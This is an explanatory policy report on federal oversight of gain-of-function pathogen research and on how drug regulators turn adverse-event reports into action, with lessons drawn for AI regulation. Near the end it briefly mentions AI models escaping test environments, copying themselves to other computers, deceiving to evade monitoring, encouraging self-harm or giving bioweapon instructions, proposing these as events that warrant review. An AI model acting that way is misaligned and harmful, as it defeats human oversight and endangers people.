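In 2011, two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways are similar to ours. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, paid for both studies.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee, reviewed the papers before publication. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members thought the work was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. They also feared that someone could use the details to make such a virus, so they advised publishing the papers without those details. The advice wasn't binding, but NIH agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature*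 held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

In February 2012, the researchers presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting and then revised their papers. By mid-month, the board was under pressure to change its advice, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. David Fidler, a professor of international law, told the magazine, "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it."

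The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

The members disagreed partly about the facts. The majority believed that Fouchier's mutations didn't produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority believed they did, and that someone could soon misuse the paper. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials spot dangerous strains in the wild, while the minority doubted that wild viruses would evolve the same way.

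The reversal doesn't prove that the first warning was a false alarm. The papers had changed, the members had seen new data and heard a classified briefing, and a third of them still opposed publishing Fouchier's results. The pressure on the board makes it harder to tell how much the new evidence influenced the reversal.

The bigger problem was that the board first saw the work after the experiments were over and the papers were written, so it could advise only on how much to reveal. The board itself said that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research.

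### Lists of microbes

In 2012, the government launched a policy for reviewing dangerous pathogen research, the day before the board announced its reversal. It applied to federally funded research that used any of 15 listed microbes or toxins in certain kinds of experiment. A companion policy in 2014 told universities and other institutions how to review such work. Researchers had to identify relevant projects, their institutions assessed the risks, and the funding agency approved a plan to reduce them.

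A laboratory can check a list in minutes, but a list covers only what someone has added to it. This list included highly pathogenic bird flu but no coronavirus, although SARS, a coronavirus disease, had killed more than 770 people after it appeared in 2003.

The government also has a longer, legally binding list under the Federal Select Agent Program, and laboratories that hold the microbes on it must register and accept inspections. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), officials were reluctant to add SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because hospitals and testing laboratories would have faced extra reporting and inspections during the pandemic. The law let the government waive those requirements for no more than 60 days. In November 2021, officials instead added certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus.

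Lists can be precise when scientists already understand a microbe. The binding list included a strain of mpox that kills about 10% of the people it infects, but not the milder strain behind the 2022 outbreak. This precision is not possible for a virus that appeared last month or one that no laboratory has made yet.

### Four referrals in seven years

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH identified 21 projects with affected experiments. The pause ended in 2017, when NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a framework based on judgement.

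The 2017 framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens": microbes that could cause a pandemic and that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent. It worked in four steps:

1. A funding agency looked through the proposals it was considering. In practice this was nearly always the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH.
2. If it "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create, transfer or use such a microbe, it referred the project to a review group at HHS.
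3. The group weighed the risks and benefits, looked for safer ways to answer the same question, and judged whether the laboratory could do the work safely.
4. The group made a recommendation, which the funding agency could reject.

The HHS P3CO Framework excluded microbes found in nature, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and vaccine production. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates the reviews, lists every project the review group has considered.

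| Referred | Subject | Review group's view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | NIAID funded it |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu between mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID funded it |
| 2019 | Influenza research centres | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other work |
| 2024 | Not public | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | No funding |

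The two projects from 2018 were left over from the pause, so the agencies referred only two new projects in about seven years. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed microbes and toxins, according to GAO. Most of those probably didn't need referral, since working with a dangerous microbe doesn't necessarily mean enhancing it. NIAID rarely made referrals, but these figures aren't enough to determine how many it should have made.

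The group was effective on the four projects it did see. It secured changes to two, and the enhancement work in the other two never received funding. GAO's 2023 account of the 2019 case describes a milder intervention, in which the group found the project acceptable with extra safeguards and NIH then funded a version without the enhancement work. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right because HHS doesn't publish how the group applies its criteria.

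The count also leaves out experiments that researchers dropped before a referral. NIAID's committee could tell researchers that a project would need the department's review and let them remove the risky part instead. Some probably did, and those successes would have gone unrecorded.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The most disputed case never reached the HHS group. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, won a NIAID grant in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, during the funding pause, NIAID staff asked whether the pause covered the institute's plan to make hybrid bat viruses.

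An NIH committee discussed whether EcoHealth's proposal needed stricter scrutiny and then let it through. Emails obtained by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know suggest that the committee relied on assumptions instead of investigating further (*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*). NIAID accepted EcoHealth's argument that the hybrid viruses were unlikely to be more dangerous to people, but required EcoHealth to stop the experiment and tell the agency if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

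NIH later decided that the 2017 framework didn't apply either, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. In one experiment, mice with a human receptor got sicker from a hybrid than from its parent virus. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, but EcoHealth said it had done so in 2018. In January 2023, the HHS inspector general found that NIH had used its discretion not to refer the project and had monitored it poorly. One progress report had arrived almost two years late.

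NIH's original decision is defensible if the mouse result was a surprise, as the agency said, but its handling of the project afterwards is harder to defend. The growth condition shows that staff had thought a dangerous result possible, but they depended on the grant holder to report it, and no reviewer outside NIH looked at the project again. The case provides little evidence about the origin of COVID-19, because the hybrids NIH knows of were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it.

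Congress has since tried to fix this with a law passed in December 2022 (reproduced by CustomsMobile). The law requires the government to identify and review federally funded projects that unexpectedly produce enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential, even if the oversight policy didn't initially cover those projects.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported that they had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected, compared with none for Omicron and all for the original strain. These mice are unusually vulnerable to the virus, so the percentages are a poor guide to the danger for people.

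NIAID officials said the university hadn't cleared the experiment with them and that they had learned of it from the news. The university replied that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. It also said that NIAID's money had paid only for tools and techniques, and that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus.

Whether the scientists had "enhanced" a virus depends on which strain the hybrid is compared with. It was deadlier than Omicron but less deadly than the original strain, and the framework didn't specify which comparison mattered. The binding list didn't settle the question either, because it omitted SARS-CoV-2 and its entry for hybrids covered only those made with the 2003 SARS virus.

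Before the experiment was done, nobody at the federal level had considered whether it was dangerous enough to need a federal review, and it is not clear that it was. A trigger that depends on federal funding can also miss research that a university or company pays for itself, and GAO found that HHS had little oversight of privately funded work.

### Why projects escaped review

One explanation is that NIAID had a conflict of interest, because it decided whether others should review research that it wanted to fund. White House guidance had suggested giving this decision to an office that didn't report to the head of the agency proposing the funding. For grants to outside scientists, NIAID instead used its own programme officers and then an internal committee.

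However, every referral up to September 2022 came from NIAID, and it told its staff to err on the side of inclusion, so its record is not that of an agency trying to avoid review. The EcoHealth decision could be explained equally well by NIAID protecting its own projects or by an honest mistake about an uncertain experiment.

The criteria were also vague. GAO found in 2023 that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Under either reading, an experiment with a one-in-five chance of producing a pandemic virus would not be referred, though most people would want it reviewed. HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help, while NIH officials considered the criteria well defined. By December 2025, HHS had still not written the standard that GAO recommended.

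Other criteria were clear but too narrow. The framework covered only microbes likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. NSABB (2023) warned that this could lead reviewers to overlook research on other potential pandemic pathogens. A virus that spreads extremely well but kills only a small share of the people it infects can still kill millions. The board wanted the definition to include at least moderately transmissible pathogens (Washington Examiner, *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*).

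Finally, only the funding agencies could refer a project for review. The HHS group couldn't open a review itself, and a worried virologist at another university had no way to submit a project to it. The EU's scientific panel on AI is better placed because its members can start preparing an alert without the AI Office's permission.

The best explanation for why the misses went uncorrected is that projects had no second route to review. Anyone who refers projects will sometimes make mistakes, out of self-interest or because a rule is unclear, and under the 2017 framework one mistake by the funding agency was enough to keep a project from review. But outsiders could have used a second route only for projects they knew about. HHS did not publish descriptions of the proposals it reviewed until an agency had decided to fund them, and critics of Boston University's experiment learned of it after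 it was over.

### Wider rules since 2024

In May 2024, the White House published a policy that kept a longer list for some research. The policy also covered any pathogen, listed or not, that scientists could reasonably expect to become a serious pandemic threat, even if it caused only moderate disease. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists.

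Researchers and their own institutions still made the first check. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control, objected in *New USG DURC policy* that the department funding the research would also make the national security decisions, and called for independent oversight within the government.

The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. In June, NIH told grant holders to review their current work and suspended or ended support for projects that met the order's definition, according to the University of Maine. By September 2025, the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025). The government approved one on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

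In the new policy, the United States Government (2026) describes a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is meant or likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Projects that might produce such an outcome go through several checks:

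1. The lead researcher must state in writing whether the project qualifies, and the institution must certify the application.
2. For a project that might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution, none with a conflict of interest, assesses the risks and benefits with the researcher.
3. The funding agency checks these statements and looks for projects that the researchers should have identified but didn't.
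4. A single independent review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.

The policy deals with some of the old weaknesses. Under it, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which would include the one-in-five experiment. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. If an approved or unreviewed project unexpectedly starts to look like banned research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

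Under the 2017 framework, the HHS group never saw the projects that agencies had decided not to refer. The review body may now randomly audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say their work doesn't qualify, but the policy doesn't require it to. Outsiders still have no formal route for referring a project. If researchers wrongly cleared ten projects in a year, a 25% audit would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 25% chance of including any particular one. Audits are therefore better at revealing that a referral system is failing than at stopping a particular dangerous experiment, and reviewers would still need to recognise the problem in the statements they audited.

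The policy doesn't ban purely computational research, such as designing a new microbe with software, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. A biology model below every AI threshold could therefore fall outside this policy too, at least until somebody proposes to build what it designs.

It is too early to know how well the new system works. The deadline for creating the review body was in mid-October. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which would be mid-November, but another gives them 180 days, which would be mid-January 2027. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described all flagged research as paused.

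### Virologists' objections

Many virologists and other microbiologists argue that broad criteria stop useful research along with the dangerous kind. The 2025 halt is good evidence for this. It suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and didn't directly involve a pathogen.

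The earlier pause also delayed research that reviewers later accepted. Two of the bird flu projects passed scientific review in 2013, lost their funding for the disputed experiments in October 2014, and didn't get it back until 2019. The HHS group concluded that no safer method could have answered the same questions as well.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down all research in the new policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of banning research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research, according to SEJ (*New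 U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

Some supporters of tighter control also have doubts. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, said officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to mice so they can test drugs on the animals. This changes which species the virus infects, which is one of the seven outcomes, so how the policy applied to the project would depend on whether officials thought it could seriously harm society.

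The harm from a delay depends on how useful the research is, which scientists disagree about. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses.

The virologists' objection is much stronger against bans and long suspensions than against review. A 90-day review delays a useful project by about three months, plus the time needed to prepare the paperwork, while the 2014 pause delayed two projects by more than four years. Since 2025, however, suspicion alone has been enough for NIH to pause a project, even when the researchers doing the work had flagged it only as *potentially* dangerous. That gives scientists a reason not to flag their own borderline experiments, and the new system still depends on them to flag their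 work first.

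## How do drug regulators turn a few reports into action?

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects in a shared database, screen them for unusual patterns, and have experts investigate the patterns that look most worrying. A handful of reports can be enough to start an investigation, or to stop a drug's use if the harm is grave and distinctive. Anyone who prescribes or takes a drug can give the first warning, whereas pathogen research mostly gets a special review only if the scientists or their funder flag it.

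Regulators need these reports because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case.

Regulators look in the reports for a safety signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) adds that the link must be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action", or plausible enough to be worth checking. A signal doesn't establish that the medicine caused the harm. The patient's illness or another medicine could be the cause, according to the agency's *Signal management* page.

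### From the patient to the database

A usable report needs only an identifiable patient, someone to report the case, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The doctor or patient doesn't have to show that the drug caused the reaction. National authorities and drug companies pass the reports on to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's EU-wide database. They have 15 days to send a serious case and 90 days to send any other.

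In 2025, the EudraVigilance database received about 1.77 million reports on medicines already in use, covering about 1.13 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). There are more reports than cases because many cases have follow-up reports.

The reports use a standard dictionary of medical terms, so a computer can count reports of the same reaction from Lisbon and Oslo together. Duplicates are a constant problem. If three companies each report the same patient, one case looks like three, which is enough to meet some of the thresholds below. The agency's staff checked about 203,000 pairs of suspected duplicates in 2025.

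### The statistical screen

Nobody can read 1.77 million reports closely, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones to read first. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which sorts all the reports in a database into four groups:

| | Reports of the harm | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| **The drug in question** | a | b |
| **All other drugs** | c | d |

proportional reporting ratio = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

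The ratio divides the share of the drug's reports that mention the harm by the same share for all other drugs. If the drug has nothing to do with the harm, the two shares should be similar and the ratio close to 1.

In an invented example, a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, 12 of which mention liver failure, and 199,000 reports about other drugs, 400 of which mention it. Liver failure therefore appears in 1.2% of the new drug's reports and about 0.2% of the others, a ratio of about 6.

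By a customary rule, a drug and a harm deserve a closer look if they meet three conditions:

- The ratio is at least 2.
- There are at least three cases.
- The chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the drug and the harm were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time.

The invented drug passes easily. If there were no link, we would expect about two of its reports to mention liver failure, but 12 do, and chi-squared is about 48.

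The European Medicines Agency has tested a slightly different rule, which requires three reports and a ratio whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 3.4 to 10.6. On past data, the rule flagged 217 of 405 important side effects (54%) earlier than regulators had found them. That is a useful gain, but the rule gave no head start on nearly half of the side effects.

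These rules are fixed thresholds, so they trade false alarms against misses, as a compute threshold does. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio. A drug that raises a risk modestly tends to have a modest ratio, so requiring a higher ratio would miss it even if it harmed many people.

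Drug regulators can check how well their thresholds work, because they have long lists of suspected side effects that later proved real. They can apply a threshold to old reports and count the real side effects it catches, the ones it misses and its false alarms. AI regulators have no comparable list of models that turned out to be dangerous.

### Why a high ratio isn't proof

The formula compares reports with other reports. It doesn't include how many people took the drug or how many fell ill without anyone reporting it, so a ratio of 6 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure six times as likely.

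The illness the drug treats can produce a high ratio. Patients on a new drug for liver disease will have more liver failure than other patients even if the drug is harmless. Publicity can also raise the ratio, because doctors who have read about a possible side effect are more likely to notice and report it.

When researchers applied the customary rule to British reports on 15 newly marketed drugs, they got 481 flags. About 70% were for side effects doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness. Only 17%, or 80 flags, needed further investigation.

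The screen can also hide a real harm. Suppose a newspaper reports that the invented drug causes a mild rash, and 9,000 patients then report rashes. The 12 cases of liver failure are now 12 out of 10,000 reports. The ratio falls from about 6 to 0.6, so the drug no longer meets the threshold, even though it is as dangerous as before.

### Events that bypass the statistics

Partly because the screen can miss things, the European Medicines Agency keeps a list of "designated medical events", which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. Examples include acute liver failure, aplastic anaemia (in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells) and severe skin reactions that can kill. Staff look at reports of these events whatever the ratio is, so one report can prompt a review.

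A single report means more for these conditions because they have few other common causes. If a healthy person's skin starts to peel off a week after starting a new drug, the drug is a likely cause. A heart attack in a 70-year-old is much weaker evidence against a drug, since many people that age have heart attacks anyway.

The list has to stay short to be useful. The European Medicines Agency considered giving priority to every report that mentions a death, but warned that this could produce many false signals, because seriously ill people take a lot of medicines and many die of their illness.

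Both methods can miss harms. The list covers only harms that someone thought to include, while the screen is poor at detecting harms that often have other causes, such as the heart attacks linked to the painkiller rofecoxib.

### From signal to recommendation

In the EU, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, part of the European Medicines Agency, decides what to recommend about a signal. The agency's 2017 guideline describes the steps:

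1. **Detection.** The agency and national authorities divide the drugs between them and screen the reports, monthly for many drugs and at least every six months for the rest. They also read the scientific literature.
2. **Validation.** Staff check whether the side effect is already known, how strong the evidence is and how much it matters to patients. They look for cases in which the timing fits, no other cause is likely, and the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped the drug or came back when the patient took it again. The guideline sets no deadline for this step.
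3. **Confirmation.** The committee member or country responsible for the drug has 30 days to decide whether the committee should examine the signal.
4. **Priority.** The committee considers how severe the harm is, how many people take the drug and whether they have alternatives. It then decides how quickly to act and whether it needs more data.
5. **Assessment.** The company normally has two months to supply data, and the committee has two more to assess them. Difficult cases can go through several rounds.
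6. **Recommendation.** The committee may recommend a new warning, a letter to doctors, a further study, a formal review of the drug or no action. The agency publishes the recommendation.

On this timetable, a signal that needs company data can take about five months after validation, plus any wait for the committee's next meeting. There are faster routes for emergencies. A company must report an urgent safety problem within three working days of recognising it, and authorities can use a rapid alert system between meetings. They can also restrict a drug before the assessment is finished.

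This procedure makes it much easier to start an investigation than the EU's procedure for AI alerts does. If several committee members or countries share responsibility for a drug, any one of them can put a signal before the committee by confirming it, whereas the scientific panel on AI needs a majority of its 60 members to send an alert. A committee member who declines to confirm a drug signal must also give the agency and the committee a reason, which the agency passes on to the companies, while the AI Office can close an alert without explaining why.

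The difference is partly due to experience. Companies expect confirmed drug signals several times a month, so one does little damage to a company's reputation, but the first AI alert will be news.

The rules for companies have changed since 2017. In a pilot that began in 2018, the EU had companies search the shared database for certain drugs and notify regulators of any signal they found. By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 separate notifications, considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has dropped the requirement, and the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) scheduled a matching update to the guideline for the second quarter of 2026.

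The pilot is poor evidence that companies' warnings are worthless, because the companies were searching data that the regulators were already screening. AI developers, by contrast, hold test results and usage records that no regulator has.

### What the signals led to in 2025

Very few reports end in a recommendation, as the figures in the agency's annual report show.

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
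| Reports received on medicines in use | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals reviewed by the agency | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals assessed by the committee | 60 |
| – led to new product information | 26 |
| – needed only routine monitoring | 12 |
| – led to a formal review of the medicine | 1 |
| – still under assessment at the end of the year | 21 |

The agency closed about three-quarters of the 1,201 potential signals without validating them. Only 33 had reached the committee by the end of the year, and national authorities supplied the other 27 of the committee's 60 signals. Most of the signals that the committee had finished with (27 of 39, or 69%) led to new product information or a formal review.

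The authorities got similar results over a longer period by checking many weak signals briefly and then examining a few carefully. In the committee's first six years, from 2012, the authorities assessed about 26,000 potential signals and the committee made 453 recommendations, according to Citeline, a pharmaceutical news service. Just over half of these were for changes to the drug's label.

Most of the new product information in 2025 concerned harms that doctors can manage if they know about them. The committee recommended warnings about appendicitis with clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, and about a rare brain infection with some cancer treatments that use the patient's own immune cells. It also recommended mentioning that afatinib, a lung cancer drug, can make eyelashes grow.

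The formal review of a live vaccine against chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, began after some elderly recipients needed hospital treatment. In May 2025 the committee told doctors not to give the vaccine to people aged 65 or over during the review. It lifted that restriction in July but advised using the vaccine only for people at significant risk of infection.

Screening the database produced 68% of the potential signals that the agency reviewed in 2025. Another 27% came from the scientific literature, where a doctor may describe only one or two patients. Observant doctors were almost the only safeguard when thalidomide went on sale, and regulators still use their observations alongside statistics.

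### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. On 16 December 1961 *The Lancet* published a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have a congenital abnormality, but that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities. He asked whether other readers had seen the same thing.

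The letter was strong evidence even though it contained no trial, control group or count of patients. The rate was about 13 times what he expected, and the babies had limb defects that most obstetricians might never see in their careers.

Thalidomide was already off the market in West Germany and Britain when the letter appeared, though people often credit the letter with getting the drug withdrawn. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had independently collected cases and warned the German manufacturer in mid-November. The company withdrew the drug within two weeks, after a newspaper reported his suspicions. Once two doctors on different continents had described the same rare defects, coincidence was no longer a reasonable explanation.

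The warnings worked quickly, but they came four years after the drug went on sale, when it had already harmed more than 10,000 babies. No country had a system for collecting such cases, so a doctor who saw one affected baby had no way to learn that other doctors had seen one too. In response, Britain set up its national reporting scheme in 1964.

The United States avoided most of the harm thanks to a different letter. In December 1960 a Scottish doctor wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing it for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read the letter and asked the company for more safety data. She was still waiting for a satisfactory answer when news of the birth defects arrived, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Kelsey had suspected nerve damage rather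 than birth defects, but that was enough because her job was to decide whether the drug needed more study.

McBride's later career shows the risk of relying on one expert's instinct. He campaigned against Debendox, another drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits. But large studies found no link with birth defects, and the same combination of ingredients returned to the American market in 2013. In 1993 an Australian tribunal struck McBride off the medical register for scientific fraud in related research.

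### The 2021 vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. They knew of six women, aged 18 to 48, who within about two weeks of vaccination had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain. One had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so there was fewer than one known case per million doses.

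The six women with clots also had low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Low platelets normally cause bleeding, so the combination was extremely rare. European regulators had also seen it in the previous weeks after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology. Without the low platelets, six clots of this kind wouldn't have been remarkable. They occur in very roughly one person in 100,000 each year, so 6.8 million people would have two or three in an average two-week period.

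One reason to act at once was that doctors usually treat clots with heparin, a blood thinner that could have made this condition worse. The pause gave officials time to tell doctors how to recognise and treat the condition, and to look for unreported cases.

By the time the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 23 April, the count had risen to 15 confirmed cases, including three deaths, among about 8 million doses. All the patients were women, and the rate among women under 50 was about seven per million. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination, and the agencies ended the ten-day pause that same day, with a new warning about clots.

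The European Medicines Agency reached a similar view of the evidence but did not ask anyone to stop using the vaccine. On 20 April it concluded that a link was possible, recommended a warning and said that the benefits still outweighed the risks. But Johnson & Johnson had already voluntarily delayed its European launch, so the agency had less need to impose a pause.

In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% just after it, while the share who considered it unsafe rose from 26% to 39%. Confidence recovered little after regulators lifted the pause, and most Americans who got vaccinated later chose another vaccine.

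It is harder to say whether the pause put people off vaccination altogether. The number of Americans vaccinated each day began to fall in mid-April, but many of the people most eager for a vaccine had already had one by then, so the decline might have happened anyway. Staying silent would also have been risky for officials, because people might have lost trust in every vaccine if journalists had found the cases first.

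The early reports had identified a real risk. In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose other vaccines where they could, and in May 2022 the FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine mainly to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another. By then officials had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths. People disagree about whether the first six cases justified a full pause or only a prominent warning. A pause was easier to defend in the United States because two other vaccines were widely available. In a country that depended on this vaccine, ten days without it could have caused more deaths from COVID-19 than the clots would have.

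### The evidence behind drug withdrawals

Withdrawing a drug is the most drastic step a regulator can take, and it has often rested on weak evidence. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked for the best evidence available before each of the 462 drugs was first withdrawn. Nearly all of these withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013.

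| Best evidence before withdrawal | Share of drugs |
|---|---|
| Case reports and similar studies | 71% |
| Reasoning about how the drug works, including animal studies | 12% |
| Non-randomised studies that followed patients | 9% |
| Randomised trials | 6% |
| Systematic reviews | 1% |

The same team found the same pattern among 95 withdrawn drugs linked to deaths. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* reported that only eight of those withdrawals were based on randomised comparisons. The team suggests that regulators were often acting on the precautionary principle, which requires the company to show that a suspect drug is safe.

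Regulators rely less on case reports alone than they used to. Case reports were the best evidence against 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, but against only 35% of the 26 launched from 2000 to 2008. They still contribute to most decisions. PharmaTimes (2024) reports that, among 35 products withdrawn in Europe for safety reasons between 1999 and 2016, case reports supported 91% of the withdrawals and randomised trials supported 60%. Observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care, supported 17% of withdrawals at the start of that period and 80% at the end. Case reports now usually prompt an investigation that produces other evidence before the drug is withdrawn.

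These studies include only drugs that were withdrawn, so we can't tell from them how often similar reports were false alarms. They also don't show that every withdrawal was right. Onakpoya and colleagues found that 39% of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country, which suggests that regulators looking at similar evidence often disagreed.

Regulators that acted on weak evidence didn't necessarily act quickly, either. The median time from the first report of a side effect to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Side effects were reported sooner for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports didn't lead to a faster response. Some of the delay was probably justified, since a first report is rarely convincing by itself. But better reporting helps patients only if someone acts on the reports.

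Manufacturers also take drugs off the market themselves. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 166 drugs removed from the American market since 1955. The FDA withdrew 78, and the manufacturers discontinued the other 88. Some of those manufacturers may have had commercial reasons, but a company facing lawsuits and a worrying signal has good reason to stop selling a drug before the regulator tells it to.

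### What AI oversight would need

AI regulators lack three things that make this system work.

The first is a common reporting database. Developers send incident reports to separate authorities in Europe and California, and volunteers collect other incidents from the news. Nobody combines these reports in a standard form, so two authorities could each receive one report of the same strange behaviour and dismiss it as a fluke, as doctors did with the first thalidomide babies.

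AI regulators also don't know how many people have been exposed. American officials could report six cases in 6.8 million doses because clinics had recorded the doses. The developer of a closed model can count its users but may not tell a regulator, and nobody can count the users of a model that anyone can download. Regulators could still use statistical screening, because the proportional reporting ratio needs only reports. With a common database, they could check whether one chatbot accounts for an unusual share of the reports about self-harm. But they couldn't tell how likely the harm was or whether the benefits outweighed it.

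Finally, there is no agreed list of harms for AI. Drug regulators have a dictionary for describing every reaction and a short list of events that always deserve review. California's definition of a critical safety incident and the categories in the EU's code of practice are a start, but they differ. One reporter could use "deception" to mean a deliberate attempt to escape monitoring, while another could use it to mean an invented footnote.

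The short list would be the easiest of the three to copy because it needs neither a large database nor a count of users. It might include a model breaking out of its test environment, copying itself to another computer, or giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Experts could examine any single report of such an event, however much compute was used to train the model.

The full drug system suits harms that happen to one person at a time, because a regulator can learn from the first six patients and protect the next million. AI regulators could do the same with a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but not with a model that helps someone cause an epidemic, because the first case might already be a catastrophe. For that kind of danger, the reports would have to cover test results and near misses.

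## How much evidence should an alert require?

A specific and plausible reason for concern should be enough for an alert, but an authority needs much stronger evidence before it takes a model off the market.

### The cost rule

An action is worth taking when this holds:

probability of danger × harm the action would avert > cost of the action

Dividing an action's cost by the harm it would avert gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of danger at which the action is worth its cost. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical model that would do €1 billion of harm if it were dangerous and nobody acted.

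| Step | Cost | Harm averted if the model is dangerous | Break-even probability | Evidence to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | €0.5 million | €50 million | 1% | A specific, plausible reason for concern |
| Evaluate the model | €5 million | €100 million | 5% | One credible sign of danger, such as an expert estimate |
| Require extra safeguards | €40 million | €400 million | 10% | A positive result from a test with known error rates |
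| Withdraw the model | €480 million | €800 million | 60% | Independent kinds of evidence that agree |

The €50 million in the first row is the value of the better decisions that documents make possible, since documents don't stop an attack themselves. An alert belongs in the same row. It takes officials up to two weeks of work and may hurt the company's reputation if it leaks. If the AI Office could handle only ten alerts a year, the harm from a weak alert would also include displacing a better one.

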